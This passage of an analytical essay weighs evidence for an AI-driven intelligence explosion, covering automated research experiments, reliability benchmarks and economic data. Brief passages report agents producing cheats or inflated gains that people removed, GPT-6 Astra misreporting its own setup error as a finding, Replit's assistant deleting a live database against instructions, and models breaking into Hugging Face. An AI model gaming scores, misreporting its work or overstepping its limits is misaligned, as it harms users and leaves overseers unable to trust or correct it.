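In each of these studies, agents did most or all of the work of running the experiments. The table shows what happened at the other stages. It includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent from 2025, because that agent repeated its loop many times.

| Experiment | Choosing the problem | Designing the method | Judging the result | Training a successor | Repeating the loop |
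|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method | People | AI, mostly from older ideas | Fixed score, with people removing inflated gains | No, only a test model | No |
| Shadow evaluations | People | AI | Authors of the original papers | No | No |
| Weak model training a strong one | People | AI | Fixed score, with people disqualifying cheats | No, only a small model | No |
| Ten kinds of bad behaviour | People | AI | Fixed scores and an AI monitor | Partly, in one further run | No |
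| Code optimisation | People | AI | Fixed score | No | No |
| PostTrainBench | People | AI | Fixed score | No, only small models | No |
| The AI Scientist | AI, within a theme set by people | AI | People, then blind reviewers | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | AI | Fixed score | No, only new code around the same model | Yes, for 80 generations |

The further run came closest to training a successor. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. Anthropic reports that the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution needed only about 2,000 training examples. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 changed Opus 4.8's behavior without making it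 more capable, and people had built the early version.

OpenAI has described a contrary case, reported by The Decoder, in which GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt. This was production work, and OpenAI said it saved researchers several weeks. However, Luna was not a more capable successor to Sol. Kirgis and colleagues add that the 81-page system card does not mention Sol's contribution.

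### Why some experiments succeeded

The obvious difference is the score, which helps most when there is still plenty of easy improvement to find. An agent that can measure every attempt can keep what works and try again, even if it has little idea why it works. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment started from a method that left 77% of the gap open. Epoch AI's agents also had a score, but they started from a strong baseline and failed.

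When each trial takes half an hour on one GPU, a team of agents can succeed even if most of its ideas fail. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible for small experiments, but much less so for decisions about a training run that lasts three months and uses a large share of a company's chips, because nobody can run it 150 times.

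The successful agents also relied heavily on published ideas. When they worked on flattery, 98% of their methods used one known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-flattering answers. In another test, the AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents started at 3,290 steps and knew that someone had already claimed a record of 2,600, so they had reason to keep searching. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such record to aim for, and they gave up early.

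Finally, the successes and the failures were graded by different standards. Any improvement, however dull, raises a fixed score, while researchers judge a paper by whether it answers their question. This difference must explain some of the gap in results.

The kind of work that makes up most AI development determines whether the successes or the failures are the better guide to AI's effect on it. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up research a great deal without being able to run it. Anthropic would then pass the attribution test but not the autonomy test.

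### What such tests can miss

The budgets are small by the standards of an AI company. In the shadow evaluations, an agent had $3,000 for six days, while the heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation were spending more than $7,000 a day. More money might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and then had very little left to scale up its best idea, but it would not have helped the agents that left most of their budgets unspent.

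Results also depend on how the agents are organised. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic gave each of the nine agents a different starting hint, and they recovered about four times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Without the hints, the agents all settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the humans. They also made much less progress when they had to follow a fixed workflow. A test of one agent, or of a badly organised team, may be a poor guide to what a company could get from thousands of agents after months of adjustment.

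Outside researchers usually can't test the strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain the model's poor result in Epoch AI's test. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic as saying that an early version of one of its models was stronger at AI research than the version it released. The models in a study are also several months old by the time it is published. But METR had access to evidence about unreleased models, and it too found that AI working by itself could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training.

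Contamination, by contrast, makes AI look more inventive than it is. A model that has read about a discovery can reproduce it even if it could not have made the discovery itself, as GPT-6 Astra's score on the SDPO task showed. Each new model has more recent training data, so researchers have to keep finding unpublished work to test models on.

Tests can also overstate AI's abilities because people set up the work in advance. They write the scoring program, prepare the starting code and choose a problem that the agents have a chance of solving. AI systems have become very good at this kind of work. *AI R&D Automation* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems,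 which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### A decisive experiment

In the missing experiment, the successor would take over the research. The experiment could start with a model, A, and a fixed stock of chips. An outside group would write a broad set of tests in advance and keep them hidden. A would receive one instruction, to build a more capable general-purpose model, and people would make no further research decisions until the experiment ended. A would choose the problems, run the experiments, train model B and decide when B was ready. B would then use the same chips for the same length of time to build C, and so on for at least four or five generations.

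The limit on chips would have to cover all compute, including what the agents run on. Otherwise a later generation might do better only because it had more compute. People could watch the experiment and stop it, but any human repair, even fixing a bug in the agent software, would count as a failure of autonomy.

A comparison group would be just as important. In these runs, A would remain the researcher in every round and improve its latest model without handing over to it. If models improved faster in the runs with a handover, that would show that better models are also better at building models, as Good's argument requires. If they improved at the same rate in both sets, AI would be doing research autonomously, but its improvements would not be speeding up further improvement. Each set would need several runs, since one chain of models could succeed or fail by luck.

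The change in percentage gains from one round to the next would then help with the other tests. Shrinking gains would mean that the autonomous loop was running down, and equal gains would mean steady exponential growth. If the gains kept rising while the chips and the human contribution stayed fixed, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, at least during the experiment.

The difficulty is that any model capable of doing research is very expensive to train from scratch. In existing experiments, a strong agent therefore improves a weak model that could never take its place. A cheaper version could start every generation from the same pretrained weights and have each agent post-train the next. Sonnet 5's 60 hours of work on Opus 4.8 suggests that each round might take only days. But the shared starting weights would limit how far the models could improve, and the experiment would test only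 part of the loop because it leaves out pretraining.

It would also be dangerous at full scale, because people would lose much of their control if they no longer made the decisions. OpenAI has said it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and it paused some of its reinforcement learning after its models broke into Hugging Face. A company might therefore have good reason never to run the experiment, even if it expected to succeed.

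## Tests of broad superhuman reliability

Whether AI consistently does most kinds of work better than experts depends on three properties that people often confuse. A system's ceiling is the best work it can produce. Its consistency is how often it reaches a given standard when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly. Its breadth is the range of work it can do to that standard. A pocket calculator has a superhuman ceiling and almost perfect consistency at arithmetic, but hardly any breadth. A model that proves a famous theorem on one attempt in a hundred has a high ceiling but poor consistency.

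### The arithmetic of long tasks

Consistency matters most in long jobs. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened at the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. Then

chance of success = p^n

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task 60% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 95% of the time. For a 500-step task, the figures fall to under 1% and 61%. A difference in reliability that nobody would notice in a short conversation can determine whether a model finishes a week's work.

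The formula underestimates reliability when a system can find and correct its own mistakes. If the system makes a mistake on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those mistakes, p becomes 1 − e(1 − c). An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them is as reliable as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a case where the simple formula would have been badly wrong. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from scratch. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop. If each subagent had taken ten steps with 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of no mistakes would have been about 1 in 22,000. The agents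 almost certainly made many mistakes, but testing exposed enough of them for the system to work.

Testing helps less when mistakes are hard to recognize. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the same system checks its work, it may repeat the misunderstanding. Other mistakes are obvious but impossible to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which wiped a live database although its instructions forbade this.

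### Superhuman results in mathematics

The best evidence that AI's peak abilities are superhuman comes from mathematics. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers (Zvi, *AI #196*). By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). In theoretical computer science, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Fable 5.2 has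 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Zvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

Progress has been just as fast on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. Scores still depend heavily on the setup around the model. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Because people could already solve every game, a perfect score means only that AI has caught up with them, whereas the mathematical results go beyond what people had managed.

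A model can solve famous problems without being reliable. If it has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one proof, and a proof-checking program can reject the failures with little computation. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October published solutions or progress on 372 of them. A 9% success rate is extraordinary for research problems but would be far too low for tax advice.

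These results don't show breadth either. A mathematical problem is stated exactly, needs few outside facts, and has an answer that somebody can check, while an architect's brief usually has none of these advantages. Zvi quotes Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies how people use AI, as calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven.

### Easy questions, many times over

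Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) to test a model's floor, the level below which its performance doesn't drop. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, their average fell to 86%, and the best scored 92%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The models did have the ability, since all five could solve every family when only one of several tries had to succeed.

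Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, so this weakness may not disappear as reasoning improves.

These percentages don't measure how often AI gets everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the spring had failed it at least once in four tries. By November, the best models answered nearly all of the questions correctly on a single try. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over six months. People make careless mistakes too, and someone counting mugs over and over would not score 100%.

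Models are less consistent on longer tasks. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, to 91%, if it is equally likely to fail every question. The first case is easier for users to manage, because the model would fail at the same things each time.

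ShellBench tests AI agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and occasional phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time.

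Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. They tested 15 models from a 24-month period on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did worse with the reworded instructions.

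Part of this result follows from the definition of consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency p, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². A model that always fails and one that always succeeds both get the top score of 1, while one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Improving from 10% to 90% leaves the score at 0.64. They reasonably chose this definition to keep reliability separate from ability, but the score can stay flat even if the number of tasks a model gets right every time rises greatly. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have also had several successors.

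### Time horizons at 80%

METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate. The time horizon for an 80% success rate was about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces.

These two points determine the rest of the curve. If the horizon is 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, the odds of success on a task of t hours are 16/t to 1. The horizon is then about 1 hour 47 minutes at 90%, ten minutes at 99%, and one minute at 99.9%. The last two figures extrapolate beyond what METR's data can support, since one faulty task could change them considerably. But they show why a model that often finishes two days' work can still be too unreliable to do a hundred ten-minute jobs unsupervised.

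Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work inside AI companies is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Much of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which isn't far from the figure for OpenAI. The adjustment doesn't explain the whole gap, because the company data include newer models, which should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview. Real requests also tend to omit context that a colleague would know. The company figures are more relevant for judging whether AI can replace AI researchers, although they depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

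### Whole jobs

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

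Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise on 17 November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees at Epoch AI, a small research organisation, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capability index.

The test puts the models at a disadvantage in two ways. They had to get everything right at the first attempt, while employees can ask questions and revise their drafts. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and has partly automated that step in its daily work. If the organisation keeps removing tasks that AI masters, models will keep failing the remaining ones no matter how many jobs they take over.

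Other tests cover more occupations. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), which Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis built. One of its tasks is to find inconsistencies between the floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) covers the Remote Labor Index, which uses jobs that clients paid freelancers to do. *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* (Under30CEO) reports the first results of GDPx, a set of assignments from the research firm SemiAnalysis in fields such as chip design, finance and law. *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (The Decoder) covers AA-Briefcase, in which agents must work through thousands of emails, chats and files.

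| Test | Size | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | 200 projects from 83 occupations, each 3 to 8 hours for a specialist | Share of the harder requirements met | 56.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance jobs, 29 hours each on average | Jobs done as well as the freelancer did them | 41.3% |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Tasks completed | 12% at launch on 2 November |
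| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks | Tasks with every requirement met | 3%, by Claude Fable 5, which newer models have replaced |

The scores differ so much partly because some tests give credit for unfinished work. A model that meets each of a project's 20 requirements 95% of the time meets 95% of them on average but meets all 20 only 36% of the time. SemiAnalysis has since updated its results, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra in first place.

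The required standard matters just as much. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study in which people with experience of each job graded AI's work on a nine-point scale. In late 2025, the work reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, a score the researchers defined as minimally sufficient and usable without edits. At about the same time, the best model on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs, which were long projects where the work had to be as good as a professional's.

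That index has since risen faster than almost any other measure of real work. The record was 15.8% in July, and by 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, almost twice the score of the next model. AI did best at producing sound effects, logos and reports, and worst at projects whose many files have to fit together, such as a house that must look right in 3D from every side. At this pace, a conclusion about AI's breadth could be out of date within months. But the best model still falls short of the freelancer in 59% of the jobs, so AI doesn't yet pass the test even for work done entirely on a computer.

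It is much further from passing for physical work. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks in a simulation of a humanoid robot, but none of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine. Some of these failures may come from the robot's controls. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from five out of ten attempts to all ten.

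### Which people to compare AI with

AI already outperforms the average person at a wide range of intellectual work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, using tools, scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from many fields. Few people could answer more than a handful of them.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that experts score about 90%, but each expert answers questions only in their own field. An expert in medieval law who took the whole exam would do far worse than the model. So AI does better on this exam than any single person would, but worse than a panel of specialists.

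It also matters which strong human performers a model is compared with. At the hardest setting of the strategy game Slay the Spire, the best model that Epoch AI tested wins 20% of its games, while top players win an estimated 85%. The same model might well win more often than most people who own the game.

A test of broad superhuman reliability makes most sense if it compares AI with an expert in the relevant field, because people hire a lawyer for legal work and an engineer for a bridge. But the expert should work under the same conditions as the AI. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with finished jobs, which in effect gives the freelancers a score of 100% and leaves out those who missed the deadline. Experts also disagree about quality, so even excellent work would not satisfy every grader. On part of an older benchmark, human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according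 to SemiAnalysis.

A stricter test compares an AI system working alone with a team of experts who can use AI themselves. The system can beat that team only if the people add nothing or make the result worse. This test is close to Cotra's milestone of supremacy, and an AI system could fail it and still be better than any expert who works without AI.

### The cost of checking

An unreliable system can still save a great deal of time if its work is easy to check. Suppose an expert needs H hours for a task and V hours to check AI's version, and AI gets it right with probability p. If the expert checks everything and redoes the failures, the expected time is

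V + (1 − p) × H

If AI gets an eight-hour task right 80% of the time and checking takes two hours, the expected total is 3.6 hours, less than half the original time. If checking takes seven hours, the expected total is 8.6 hours, longer than the expert would take alone. Raising the success rate to 99% hardly helps, because the total is still just over seven hours. Most of the benefit comes only when AI is reliable enough for people to skip the check. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation for why AI has affected the economy less than one might expect from benchmark scores.

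People could also check only the doubtful cases, if models could identify them. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' stated confidence had moved closer to their average success rate. On the general-assistant tasks, however, it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what a user would need to decide what to check.

Checking is hardest when AI works at the edge of human knowledge, because only a few people are qualified to do it and they may need months. In mathematics, machine-checked proof has removed most of this work. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 600 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Lean checks every step, so people only have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions are stated as intended. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut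 the proof to 76,000 lines, which is closer to something people can study.

Some disproofs don't need this, since a counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to test. Tao made this point about the Jacobian conjecture. But no program can check a diagnosis, a merger or a research plan in the same way. Superhuman results in those fields might go unused for a long time because nobody could confirm them.

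### Whether an intelligence explosion needs this reliability

Chalmers's version of the argument requires only an ability that amplifies itself. Skill at AI research may be enough, even if AI is bad at other work such as law or laundry. AI can also be unreliable and still contribute to much of that research, because a laboratory can discard the ideas that don't work. Anthropic's faster progress supports this view, because METR credited most of the speed-up to AI when no model could meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary staff work.

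The opposing argument is that AI research is itself broad. Epoch AI divides it into six categories of task. Agents have done well at tasks that a program can score and badly at open-ended research, so "enough reliability in AI research" may require much of the judgement that other professions need. Some decisions, such as the design of a full training run, are also too expensive to get wrong. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models got better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, which casts doubt on how well they would learn from their own failed experiments.

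Human checking can make up for these weaknesses at first, but not indefinitely. If researchers spend a fifth of their time checking AI's results and the number of results grows tenfold, checking them all would take twice their total working hours. They could check only a sample or let AI do the checking, but either way the laboratory would depend on AI to recognise false results. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows what can happen when AI can't do this.

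An acceleration can therefore begin with unreliable AI, as long as people can catch the serious mistakes. How far it can go depends on how reliable AI is at AI research, especially at judging results. Reliability at other kinds of work matters much less if the explosion depends on software alone. If it also depends on building chip factories and power stations without waiting for people, AI would need to be reliable at a far wider range of work, including physical work, where it is still weakest.

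## Changes in the economy, work and science

If AI were already doing most expert work better than the experts, economic growth, employment and the pace of scientific progress should eventually change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven formal tests of whether economic growth was about to accelerate sharply and applied them to US data.

### Nordhaus's tests

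The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but economic growth did not rise sharply. Nordhaus explains that people cannot eat information, and that most goods also need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily people switch between goods when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, people buy so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, and growth speeds up. If σ is below 1, that share shrinks, and the slowest-improving goods eventually limit growth. Whitfill and Wu applied the same measure to researchers and chips.

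For consumers, the ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else grows at the rate

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth in the two sectors. With σ at 1.25, h₁ at 10% a year and h₂ at zero, the ratio grows by 2.5% a year. Computers, which took about 2.0% of spending in 2000, would then take 2.6% a decade later, and Nordhaus says this is almost exactly what happened. At that pace they would need more than 150 years to reach half of all spending.

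The equation for production is

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

K is the quantity of information capital, such as computers and software, A is its quality, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and slow-growing labour stops limiting output. Some of the extra output is then invested in more capital, so growth keeps accelerating. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although labour's share of income shrinks.

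| Sign | What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Goods that get cheaper fastest take a growing share | Their share fell slightly |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
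| Price of capital relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then by 0.5% |
| Capital relative to output | Rises rapidly | Fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose, but slowly |
| Wage growth | Rises | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Only the two capital shares moved in the predicted direction. Nordhaus extended their trends and found that growth would not reach his threshold of 20% a year for about a century or more.

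These results are out of date, because the data end between 2012 and 2014. The estimate of a century is also a weak forecast, since a process that feeds on itself would not follow a steady trend. But Nordhaus did address the common objection that official statistics miss the value of free online services. He put that value at about 0.7% of US output in 2015, so omitting it had lowered measured productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year.

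### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with 12 indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs but drops the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio might fall in an economy that runs on capital if each machine produces ever more. On 1 July 2026, the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall.

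The lab gave strong ratings to capital's share of income and to the share of business assets made up of software and research. It rated output and productivity growth neutral. To rate an indicator, the lab simulates how it would have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. An indicator that has risen slowly for decades can therefore be rated strong without any recent break in its trend, and the lab describes both of the strongly rated shares as continuing their historical rise.

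Real interest rates could react before output does, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect, so a jump in expected growth from 2% to 20% would raise it by 18 percentage points. Rates have not risen by anything close to that. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates neutral in June and mild in July, and both times described them as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

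But the simple model ignores risk. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from investment data that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. In their model, the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing uncertainty still want safe savings. Steady interest rates are therefore compatible with expectations of a large boom. Even 7% is far below Nordhaus's threshold, and it reflects growth that companies are betting on, which may not happen.

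### Productivity and output

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reported a rate of 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025, but growth for 2025 as a whole was only 2.3% after revision, compared with 3.2% in 2024, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Over the 12 months to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1% and output by 2.3%, so productivity growth did not pick up while AI was improving most.

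Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At that rate it doubles in 32 years instead of 47. But this period began three years before ChatGPT was released. The pandemic forced many businesses to reorganise, and it may have pushed some of the least productive out of the market.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that AI was already part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that he had found "a small cohort of power users" who automate whole processes with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. But that group may be too small to explain much. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, people used generative AI in 5.7% of all work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI made them 25% more productive in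 those hours, productivity across the economy would rise by about 1.4% once, not every year. Use has probably grown since, although Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* notes that recent surveys give conflicting results on this.

Labour's share of output is the figure that best fits Nordhaus's model. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but higher profit margins could produce the same decline without any automation. If the non-labour share, now 47%, kept rising at the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, it would take another 70 to 80 years to reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation.

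### Company revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and an annualised rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in September. It was about the same at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

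The flat stretch is poor evidence that AI progress has stalled. Hindustan Times attributes much of it to a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, and customers may also have moved to Anthropic. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's safety standards. A company that holds back its best models loses revenue even if its research is advancing quickly.

Rapid revenue growth is equally weak evidence of an explosion, because any popular new product can produce it. The figures are also rough. OpenAI's annualised figure adds subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so usage in one busy month is multiplied by twelve. Investors mistakenly estimated $70 billion by applying reported growth of 70% to a base of $40 billion, though the two companies calculate annualised revenue differently. Even if the reported figures are accurate, the two companies' combined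 revenue is $115 billion, less than half a percent of US output, and some of it comes from abroad.

### White-collar jobs and young workers

A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds a shortage of white-collar jobs in the United States. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the number of such jobs at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

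The report suggests two other causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing supports them for the early part of the decline, because GPT-4, the best model in April 2023, could do too little to replace many office workers. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2026, but a total that starts in 2023 doesn't show how much of the decline happened in each period.

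In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to show that by June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of mass displacement across the economy.

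The 19% measures how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in other jobs, such as home health care.

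Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several other explanations and found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is largest where people use AI to take over tasks rather than assist with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences began before AI was widely used. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, adds that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, so the earlier part probably had other causes. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already rejected AI as the explanation for the first version of the finding.

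Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead still counts as employed.

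Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no fall in total headcount. Employers may have turned to temporary contracts or kept their existing staff for longer, perhaps because of a weak economy. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general cause such as a weak job market.

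AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start certain careers, but this falls far short of transforming work. Nordhaus describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. Adding machines eliminated demand for their skill around 1900, but economic growth did not surge.

### A slow process: testing a drug

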